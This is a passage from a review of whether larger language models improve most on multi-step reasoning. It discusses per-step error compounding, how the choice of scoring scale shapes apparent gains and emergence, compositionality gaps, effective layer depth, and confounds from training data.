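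Zhao also ran a more direct test, comparing the same steps in a shorter and a longer task. The task was a chain of small calculations in which each result is multiplied by one listed number and added to another. Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

In a repeat of the experiment, the failure rate hardly changed on the first six steps but rose from 1.8% to 13.4% on steps 19 to 24. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. Extending the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the first 48 by 32 points. So p varies even for one model doing one kind of step. Thinking stopped Qwen3's earlier answers from lowering its accuracy in the running-sum task, but it did not keep accuracy constant in this experiment.

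Other studies also find success falling faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on repetitive tasks up to a certain length, then a sudden collapse. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had agents follow a hidden chain by calling a tool to reveal each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on eight and 13% on sixteen. If the failure rate per link were constant, 87% success on eight links would imply 76% on sixteen.

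Mittal nevertheless favours the formula, because across four tasks it fitted 28 of 36 combinations of model and task better than either a straight line or a sharp threshold. Those two alternatives are fairly easy to beat. The scores are also noisy, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 33% on chains of sixteen links but 7% on chains of four.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on jobs that involve requests to simulated web services, both as single parts and as chains of up to 20. Multiplying the success rates on the single parts predicts that the models will complete 41% of the 20-part chains they analysed, but the models completed 74%. Some of this difference comes from the grading, which checks only the final part of a chain and the earlier parts it depends on. The rest may arise because a model that succeeds on the early parts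 of a job tends to succeed on the later ones.

### What the view explains and what it leaves open

The formula p^n explains why the larger model's lead rises and falls, without assuming any special skill at long problems. It also explains how size can matter a great deal on a task that requires no stored facts, which the knowledge view does not easily explain. The running-sum and addition results are good evidence that larger models are more reliable on simple, repeated steps.

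Other evidence suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of step. In Serval's ledger of simple entries, one job was to flag any code that had appeared before. After step 173, the error rate on that job was 1.3% per step for Qwen3-8B, 0.16% for the 14B and 0.05% for the 32B, although the last figure is based on only two errors. The 32B was not dependable overall. Of its 20 runs, 6 went 400 steps without a mistake of any kind, but 5 had a mistake within the first 25 steps.

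Mittal found only a weak correlation (0.36) between reliability per step and the logarithm of model size. In Wan and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 2 points higher than gpt-oss-20b on single parts but 4 points lower on 20-part chains, with wide margins of error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measures errors on single moves in a disk-moving puzzle. Some relatively small models without reasoning training made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rate stayed steady as the number of disks grew. The paper's system gives each agent a small piece of the work, so no model has to process a long history. If larger models' advantage comes largely from handling long inputs, splitting up the work should remove that advantage.

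In the running-sum task, the larger models' advantage on each step was tiny at the start and grew as the conversation lengthened, because they lost less accuracy along the way. This conflicts with the simplest form of the view, which treats that advantage as fixed. The formula can fit this result if every step has its own p, but then a good score on single steps no longer predicts the score on a long task, and that prediction was the view's main attraction. It is partly a matter of definition whether keeping accuracy up over a long task counts as better execution or as a separate ability to combine steps, though researchers can test for it.

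The view also does not explain why a larger network should make fewer mistakes. Majority voting did not reproduce the benefit of size, and Laber and colleagues offer only tentative ideas, such as that a network's width or depth limits how much information it can combine. The formula also does not cover problems in which finding the steps is the hard part. Sinha and colleagues deliberately removed planning from their task, and summing a list requires only knowing how to add. Lin and Huang found that many of the first mistakes in smaller models came before there were any steps to carry out.

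## Whether the answer changes with the scoring scale

Whether larger models gain more on long tasks depends partly on how one measures a gain. Suppose a smaller and a larger model attempt an easy task and a hard one, with these results.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain in points | Ratio of successes | Gain in log-odds | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.09 | 1.69 | 5-fold |
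| Hard | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 1.3-fold |

If the hard task is the one with more steps, scale helps multi-step reasoning most when gains are measured in percentage points or as a ratio of successes, but not when they are measured in log-odds or as the share of errors removed. All four measures summarise the same scores correctly, but they treat the ends of the range differently. For example, going from 90% to 98% is a gain of only 8 percentage points, but it removes 80% of the remaining errors.

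### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Psychologists encountered this problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people remember less after a longer delay, and the drop is steeper in one condition than in another. The experiment measures the chance of a correct response, but a claim that people forget faster in that condition is about the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four rising curves that might link the two. The difference in forgetting remains under two of the curves, disappears under one, and reverses under the last.

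An interaction of this kind is removable, meaning that some rescaling makes the two gains equal while keeping the scores in the same order. A crossover, where the larger model is behind on one task and ahead on the other, is not removable because no such rescaling can make a loss equal to a gain. Scores of 88% on the easy task and 40% on the hard one for the larger model would produce a crossover.

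The scores in the table do not cross over, so a suitable scale can equalise the gains. For example, adding 0.168 times the log-odds to the accuracy gives a gain of 0.36 on both tasks. That scale is contrived, but it shows that we can't tell from these four scores which task gained more. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a more general rule. Comparing two models on two tasks gives three effects (model, task and interaction), and the smallest is always ambiguous. Here the model effect is 14 points, the task effect is 64 points and the interaction is 6 points (half the difference between the two gains), so the interaction is ambiguous.

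Researchers often overlook that a change of scoring scale can remove an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, examined a year of a journal on ageing and classed only 4 of its 66 significant interactions as clearly nonremovable. Many of the others were borderline cases, in which two groups tie in one condition and separate in the other. Tests of language models often show this pattern, with both models near 100% on short problems and far apart on long ones. A true tie would make the interaction nonremovable, but ties near the ceiling are hard to establish. Scores of 98 and 99 out of 100 look like a tie even if the larger model makes half as many errors.

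Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a remedy called matching. Older and younger people study a list for different times until both groups recall half of it, and the researcher then varies the delay. With language models, a researcher could give the larger model harder single steps until both models get 80% of them right, and then lengthen the task for both. If the larger model then scored higher, changing the scoring scale could not eliminate its advantage.

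The double cancellation test can detect a nonremovable interaction even without a crossover, provided there are at least three model sizes and three problem lengths. The figures below are from an example by Loftus, with new labels.

| Problems | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Long | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose that model size and problem length have separate effects that add up on some scoring scale. The medium model does better on short problems (70%) than the large model does on medium ones (65%), so shortening problems from medium to short must help more than moving from the medium to the large model. The small model does better on medium problems (45%) than the medium model does on long ones (35%), so shortening problems from long to medium must help more than moving from the small to the medium model.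 Together, these imply that the small model should do better on short problems than the large model does on long ones. But the small model scores 50% on short problems and the large model scores 55% on long ones, so no such scale exists. If the large model had scored 40% on long problems, the data would have passed this test.

Larger models sometimes score lower than smaller ones. Gopher's weak results in abstract algebra are one example, and if anything they count against the claim that larger models gain most on complex reasoning. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models do worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems. It attributes this to overthinking caused by the prompt, so a different prompt might remove the reversal, which changing the scoring scale cannot do.

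### One set of results on three scales

The choice of scale also affects the conclusions drawn from real data. Fu and colleagues' logic problems gave some of the clearest evidence that the larger model's lead widens with depth. The table compares the 4B and 32B Qwen3 models on these problems using three scales. The last column is the ratio of the logarithms of the two accuracies. If each model's chance of success were the same at every step, this would equal the ratio of the models' horizon lengths, however many steps a level takes.

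| Level | 4B | 32B | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Implied horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 4 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 92% | 99% | 7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 28% | 79% | 51 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 22% | 74% | 52 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 9% | 50% | 41 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2% | 11% | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The gain in points rises steeply with depth and then falls, but the gain in log-odds is almost the same at levels 6, 7 and 8. The log-odds figures for levels 3, 4 and 10 have standard errors of about 0.8 to 1.1, so they are compatible with a constant gain of about 2.3 at every level. The horizon ratio is too uncertain to interpret at levels 3 and 4, but it clearly falls between levels 6 and 10, so on that scale the larger model's advantage shrinks on the deepest problems. These results are good evidence that a user will see a bigger difference on problems of middling depth, but they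 do little to show that the larger model is especially good at handling depth.

### Sudden jumps and smoother scores

The best-known dispute about scoring concerns emergence, the apparent jumps in ability as models get larger. Researchers had often reported these jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring had created many of them. Two scores accounted for more than 92% of the reported cases. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

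Exact matching can make steady progress look like a jump. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98% over four model sizes, the share of five-token answers that are entirely right rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact matching, performance jumped sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer, the improvement became smooth. Larger test sets also showed that small models, which had seemed to fail completely, occasionally succeeded. On multiple-choice tasks, the LaMDA models' jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a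 model's probabilities and the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that real jumps could exist.

Its argument helps explain why longer answers can seem to gain more from scale, but a smoother score does not necessarily remove the difference. A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 90% to 98% makes on average 0.08 fewer errors on a one-token answer and 0.4 fewer on a five-token answer, so the longer answer still gains more unless errors are divided by answer length. Partial credit may also fail to measure success at the task, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

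### Replies based on loss, difficulty and chance

Critics have since shown that some jumps remain when the scoring scale changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as examples. It also argues that the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench can miss clear ones. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four model sizes give 8.5 on that formula, which is too low to count as emergence despite the obvious jump at the end.

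In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on the same mixture of text. On the exams MMLU and C-Eval and on GSM8K word problems, models of every size stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Trivia recall, reading comprehension and common sense improved from the start. The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when the team scored the probability assigned to the correct answer. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability.

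This is good evidence that some thresholds are real, but not that they depend on the number of steps. The tasks with a threshold include exams full of factual questions, and Du and colleagues suggest that general difficulty explains the difference. They also did not check GSM8K, the clearest multi-step test, with a continuous score.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined the flat stretch in performance before a jump. They sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by how badly the smaller models did on them, then scored 56 models using a variant of the Brier score. As training compute grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then better. Performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse, and then improved for good. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the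 easy questions began to improve again, when the overall score rose sharply.

Over part of that range, larger models do better on easy questions and worse on hard ones, the opposite of the claimed pattern. However, the hard questions are often misleading, and need careful reading more than long chains of steps. One of the hardest asks where heat "doesn't flow", and small models favoured an answer that would be right without the "doesn't".

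Schaeffer later found that the Brier score helps less than it had seemed to. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely performance on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions showed a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when the score compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The correlation weakens because these scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong one's rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the model now gets the question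 wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before.

More recent work suggests that some jumps are partly due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The successful group grew gradually with size, so the average improved fairly smoothly. A researcher who trained only one network per size could see either a sudden jump or a steady rise. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error.

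The same researchers found a similar split on MMLU after resetting the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retraining it 80 times. Some runs scored near 0% because the model had not learned the answer format, and the rest scored 25% or more. The 1.5B model reliably learned the format from the same training data. These are small or partly reset models, so the split may be less common in full training runs. But developers rarely train a large model twice, so it is hard to rule out that a gain on long problems comes from one lucky run.

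Other recent studies find more regularity. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17B parameters, keeping the number of tokens per parameter fixed. On twelve benchmarks, accuracy Q rose with training compute C roughly as

−log Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. Fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within 2 points on average. The average error was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points.

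The formula could help separate two of the explanations for larger gains on long tasks. If steps succeed independently, making a task longer multiplies A and leaves α unchanged. If scale helps long tasks more than this predicts, α should be larger for them. Testing this would require problems that differ only in length, which these benchmarks do not provide.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

Log-odds are infinite at scores of 0% and 100%, so the Qwen3 table leaves out levels 5, 9 and 11. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each score, but the result then depends on the number of problems in the test. At level 9, the 4B model solved none of 100 problems and the 32B model solved 20, which gives an adjusted gain of 3.9 in log-odds. The same percentages on 1,000 problems would give 6.2.

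A floor can also hide a gain entirely. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is 2.3 log-odds better than one that succeeds once in 10,000. That difference is as large as the gain the Qwen3 models showed at level 7, but both models would probably score zero on a 100-question test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one remedy, a 2024 method called PassUntil that can measure very low success rates on individual problems.

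Wrong answer keys can put the ceiling on scores below 100%. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and two models score 90% and 94%. The larger model seems to cut errors from 10% to 6%, but measured from the true ceiling of 95%, it cuts them from 5% to 1%. Krajewski and colleagues therefore offer a version of their formula with a lower ceiling.

Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing, usually

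corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison. If the hard task in the opening example offers five options, chance is 20%, and the corrected scores are 0% for the smaller model and 25% for the larger. The correction raises the hard task's log-odds gain from 0.98 to infinity, so the hard task now shows the larger gain on that scale too.

The correction assumes that a model without the answer picks at random. On the question about heat, small models gave the right option an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected by chance, so their corrected score is negative. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance level from ten very small models instead of counting the options. They also left out models within 5 points of chance, whose scores were too noisy to fit.

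### Which scale suits which purpose

Someone choosing a model should normally look at percentage points, because they convert directly into the number of jobs done correctly. With the models in the opening example, a user with 100 easy jobs and 10 hard ones would get 10 more right by switching to the larger model, 8 of them easy. Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to conclusions like this, which concern only the scores, but they do object when researchers treat the same pattern as evidence about an underlying ability.

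Log-odds are usually better for comparing abilities because they don't compress gains near 0% and 100%, but they don't remove the effect of compounding across steps. A model whose accuracy per step improves from 90% to 98% gains 1.7 log-odds on a one-step task and 2.7 on a twenty-step task, though the tasks differ only in length. A positive δ in a regression on log-odds could therefore reflect nothing more than larger models' greater reliability at each step. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend checking whether a pattern holds on several plausible scales, which would be a sensible minimum here.

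Horizon length accounts for the way errors compound on long tasks, because the ratio of two models' horizons stays the same at every length if each model's steps succeed at a constant rate. In the opening example, the smaller model's scores of 90% and 20% are consistent with a hard task made of about 15 easy ones in a row. Given its score on the easy task, the larger model should then score 73% on the hard one, but it scores only 40%, so its 20-point lead is smaller than expected. Either the hard task involves something other than more of the same steps, or the larger model loses accuracy when it has to combine them.

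## Whether larger models are better at combining steps they can already do

If combining steps adds no difficulty of its own, a model that solves two kinds of step 90% and 80% of the time should solve tasks that need both about 72% of the time, which is the product of the two rates. The three views differ on whether models reach that product. If scale only makes each step more reliable, a model of any size should reach the product of its own step success rates. If scale helps multi-step reasoning most, smaller models should fall further below that product than larger ones. Under the knowledge view, there is no reason to expect larger models to be better at combining facts that smaller ones also know.

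A model that answers a two-step problem immediately must carry out both steps in a single pass through its layers. If it writes a chain of thought instead, it can write down the result of the first step and read it back before doing the second. A model may be good at one of these methods and poor at the other.

### Combining steps in a single pass

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard measure, the compositionality gap, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. Among questions whose individual steps a model answers correctly, the gap is the share for which it gets the combined question wrong, so knowing more facts does not in itself reduce it. They tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that required recalling two facts in turn, and the gap did not shrink as the models grew.

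Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for two reasoning steps inside LLaMA-2 models of up to 70B parameters. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model must identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. Larger models were clearly better at the first step but not at the second.

More recent models do improve with size. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) showed each model ten example pairs, such as book titles and their authors' birth years, then gave it a new title and had it answer with the year immediately. To compare sizes, they used 100 examples from each of four tasks: finding a word's opposite in Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is, and giving the birth year of a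 book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the 1B Llama 3 to 39% in the 405B, and from 74% in the 1B OLMo 2 to 49% in the 32B. The improvement shrank with each increase in size, and there was none from 70B to 405B, although the 405B was an instruction-tuned version, which may have affected its score.

If a model could do the single steps in half of the 400 examples, its gap would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the overall declines. But four tasks may not be typical, because the 3B Llama's gap ranged from 20% to 100% across all 18 tasks in the study.

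Part of the decline could come from larger models answering single steps more reliably. Suppose a model answers each single step correctly nine times in ten, depending on which examples are in the prompt. Even on questions where it has passed both single-step tests, it would get both steps right again only 81% of the time. That would produce a gap of 19% even if the model had no difficulty combining steps. However, a larger model also knows more, so its gap is measured on more obscure facts than a smaller model's, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is.

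The models also had to work out the combined rule from the ten examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick stated the rule ("Add 100, multiply by 2."), the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70B Llama came much closer to closing it. Much of that model's gap in the main experiment may therefore come from trouble identifying the task rather than combining steps.

A model can answer a two-step question in one step if, for example, it has stored a direct link from a film to its director's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate results by converting the model's internal state after each layer into the words it made most likely. When the 3B Llama translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director appeared. Across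 tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.22). A second decoding method gave similar results, though both could miss results stored in another form. If larger models have stored more of these direct links, their smaller gap partly reflects knowledge. This analysis covered only models of 3B to 13B, so it can't show whether larger models have done so.

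Testing models on made-up facts rules out such shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could succeed when one of the two was real. The failures included GPT-4o, which is far more capable than the 8B model. However, facts learned in a short burst of extra training may be harder to combine than facts learned in pretraining.

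*Physics of Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by putting the facts in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and the model has to say when someone was born. Every model scored at least 99.1% when the answer took one lookup, so if combining lookups added no difficulty, they would score about 98% on two. Random guessing would score 33%. Only the largest models with the standard Transformer design, at 8B parameters and a trillion training tokens, reached about 50% on two lookups, and adding 500 tokens of background text mostly removed even that advantage. This is good evidence that combining steps in a single pass is a separate ability that appears only at large scale. It doesn't show that parameters alone produce the ability, because the largest runs also used the most training text.

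Recent commercial models are much better at combining steps they can already do. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death.

| Model | Two facts in turn | Three facts in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Accuracy falls faster as facts are added than a constant success rate per fact would predict, though the three-fact questions may also use harder facts. Gemini's 60% on two-fact questions corresponds to about 77% per fact, which would give 46% on three-fact questions, but it scored 34%. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives 17%, but it scored 7%. With four facts, all the models scored at or near chance.

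The developers do not disclose these models' sizes, and size is not the only influence, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The scores also count a question as wrong if the model missed it because it did not know one of the facts. For the two newer models, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on questions needing two facts and Opus 4 scored 17%. Gemini's figures are the least certain because its reasoning cannot be turned off, and Greenblatt had to use a workaround to suppress it.

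### Whether larger models use their extra layers

Larger models usually have more layers, which could help them combine steps. Within a single pass, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the second step has to happen later in the network than the first. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) traces these steps in questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The model first identifies John Lennon at the end of the phrase that describes him. This result then passes to the last token of the question, where the model recalls Yoko Ono.

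A model can fail at the second step of a two-step question even when it knows both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch in how different layers represent information. A looped design, which runs the same layers repeatedly, aligned the representations and made models reliably better at these questions.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the effect of skipping layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen models. The models did not rely more on later layers for questions with more steps or for harder competition problems. More reliance on later layers for multi-step questions would be expected if the models used their layers to build one result on another. In the 70B Llama, the second half of the network had little effect on later tokens and mostly refined the probabilities for the current one.

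Csordás and colleagues also trained simple linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14B Qwen2.5 model from those of the 1.5B. Layers at the same relative position matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. They used only 20 examples at each level of difficulty, so they could have missed a modest effect. The architecture itself does not rule out deeper computation, because small networks they trained from scratch on mathematics problems did use more layers for later steps.

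*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the analysis to four sizes of Qwen2.5. One of its measures of effective depth is the layer at which a model switches from mostly erasing information to mostly strengthening what is already there. The table gives this layer for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag (an everyday language test), GSM8K word problems and the AIME 2024 competition.

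| Size | Total layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| 7B | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |

The competition problems used no more layers than the word problems, and the share of layers that models effectively used changed little with size. Versions trained for reasoning did not use more layers either. Hu and colleagues conclude that these versions reason better because they write longer chains of thought, not because they compute more deeply at each token.

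Even if the share of layers before the switch stays the same, a deeper model could still have an advantage because it has more of those layers. On GSM8K, the switch comes at layer 20 in the 1.5B model and layer 46 in the 32B model, so the larger model has more than twice as many layers in which one result could build on another. Comparing the 1.5B and 7B models would help separate the two effects of size, because they have the same number of layers and depth could not explain any difference in combining steps. The measures are crude, and a different one put the effective depth of a 1.5B reasoning model at layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

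### Combining two written solutions

A model that writes out its steps doesn't have to do both in one pass. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, using 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the second problem needs the answer to the first. In the first problem of one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The number of females, 6, becomes the size of Peter's locker in the second problem. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's measures 48 cubic inches.

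They measured how far each model fell from the product of its scores on the separate problems:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the model's accuracies on the first and second problems alone, and S_comp is its accuracy on the pairs. Suppose a small model scores 85% and 80% on the separate problems and 52% on the pairs. Its Δ is 0.52 − 0.68 = −0.16, or 16 points below the product of its separate scores. A larger model that scores 95%, 94% and 88% has a Δ of about −0.01. The larger model leads by 36 points on the pairs. About 21 of those points come from its higher scores on the separate problems, which raise the product from 68% to 89%. The other 15 come from losing less accuracy when it combines the problems, and only those 15 support the claim that larger models are better at combining.

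In four families, the smaller or lower-priced model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large as the other model's, although the two scored similarly on the original test. GPT-4o mini, for example, nearly matched GPT-4o on single problems. Some families were compared by parameter count and others by price, so these are not all comparisons of known sizes. A ratio as high as 12 may also result more from a small gap in the stronger model than from a large gap in the weaker one. The 7B and 72B mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 give a cleaner comparison. They scored almost the same on single problems, but the 72B did much better on pairs, of which the 7B solved fewer than 60%.

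Hosseini and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that leaked test questions were unlikely to be it, since most models did about as well on problems with altered numbers as on the originals. The longer prompt distracted some models, which missed first problems they could solve alone, often by overlooking a word such as "each" or a phrase such as "per month". Others solved the first problem and then made a mistake on the second. Including two problems in the prompt lowered accuracy on the second only slightly when it didn't depend on the first, so the difficulty came largely from having to use the earlier answer.

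Smaller models also gained relatively more from writing their solutions as computer code, in which one function solves the first problem and a second function calls the first, so the program passes on the first answer automatically. This fits the idea that small models are worse at using earlier results, though running code also prevents arithmetic mistakes.

In the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, instruction tuning raised the smaller models' scores much more on the original problems than on the pairs. In the larger models this pattern was usually absent or reversed, even though developers had used similar or identical data and methods. A small model's score on single problems may therefore overstate how much of its skill carries over to a slightly different task. Further training can also widen the gap between the two scores in a larger model. When Hosseini and colleagues trained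 the 27B Gemma 2 on GSM8K solutions, its scores on both tests rose for the first 100 steps. By step 400 its score on single problems had risen further, but its score on pairs had dropped.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) also found that two post-training recipes produced models that knew single facts about equally well but differed greatly in how well they combined them. Some of its results for longer chains come from fewer than 15 cases and have intervals wider than ±25 points, so they are too uncertain to compare model sizes.

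### Reasoning models and longer chains

Reasoning training reduces the compositionality gap but does not remove it. On their four tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, while the other models answered directly, so the smaller gaps mainly reflect the benefit of writing out steps.

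*AgentCoMa* (2025) tests models on tasks that combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic one. Models solve the combined tasks less often than they solve both steps separately, and this gap is as large in reasoning models as in instruction-tuned ones. In about three quarters of the failures, the model could do each step on its own. Non-experts solved the combined tasks about as often as they solved both steps, so the combined wording was probably not unusually confusing.

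Some of the apparent gap comes from grading. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), each model had a composition gap on 33% to 48% of the groups of mathematics problems. Removing cases with faulty reference answers or unreadable formats lowered the range to 24% to 37%. The researchers also gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a plan and the correct answer to every intermediate step for 18 failures they had checked by hand. It solved 16 at least once in eight attempts. One success in eight is a generous standard, but the result suggests that even an 8B model can often finish such problems once it has the intermediate results.

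The closest follow-up to the paired problems is *R-Horizon* (2025), which tests 25 reasoning models on chains of up to 16 mathematics problems and gives credit only if every answer is right. It predicts each chain's score by multiplying the model's success rates on the individual problems. Actual scores fell below the prediction, and the shortfall grew with the number of problems. DeepSeek's 7B model distilled from R1 solved 93.6% of single competition problems from MATH500. At that rate it should have solved roughly 35% of the 16-problem chains, but it solved none. The 32B model from the same family dropped about 34 points less than the 7B model between single problems and 16-problem chains.

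Much of the 32B model's advantage may come from staying accurate over a longer answer. As the chains grew, the position of errors levelled off at around 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into the answer for the 7B model and 8,000 to 10,000 for the 32B model. Most errors were in solving a problem, and relatively few in working out the number to pass to the next one. The links between problems also mattered, because the 7B model did worse on linked problems than on the same number of unlinked ones.

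*R-Horizon* links benchmark problems so that a correct earlier answer gives the later problem its original number. A model that has memorized the original problem from its training data can therefore solve the later one without the earlier answer, and models sometimes got the last problem right after getting an earlier one wrong. The paired GSM8K problems are less vulnerable to this because their numbers differ from the originals.

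Training on chains of problems can make a large difference without any change in model size. The researchers trained the 7B model further with reinforcement learning, either on single problems or on chains of two or four. The last column of the table shows the single-problem score raised to the eighth power.

| Further training of the 7B model | Single problems | Chains of eight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
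| None | 93.6% | 11.8% | 59% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 70% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% | 69% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 64% |

Training on single problems improved the score on single problems and slightly lowered the score on chains. Training on chains of four closed most of the gap between the model's score on chains of eight and the product of its single-problem scores. Most of the original shortfall therefore came from a lack of suitable training and not from a limit set by the model's size.

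The same training helped less on harder problems. On AIME 2025, the model trained on chains of four solved 45.4% of single problems, which predicts about 21% of linked pairs, but it solved only 8.1% of the pairs. A larger model might do better on these problems, but *R-Horizon* reports this training only for the 7B model, so it can't show how much of the 32B's lead would remain if both had the same training.

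## Whether size or training data produces the difference

Developers rarely change only a model's size. They may also train the larger model on more text, newer text, or text with more worked mathematics, and any of these can raise scores on long problems more than on short ones. Better training text for the smaller model can also hide a real advantage of size.

### Amount and mix of text

Unequal amounts of training text matter because extra text and extra parameters seem to help with different tasks. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Roberts and colleagues that knowledge tasks benefit more from added parameters and reasoning tasks more from added data. If so, comparisons within a family like OLMo 2, whose larger models were trained on more text, will overstate how much size helps reasoning. Olmo 3 should have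 the opposite bias, since its 7B model was trained on more text than its 32B model, but the difference in text is only 8%.

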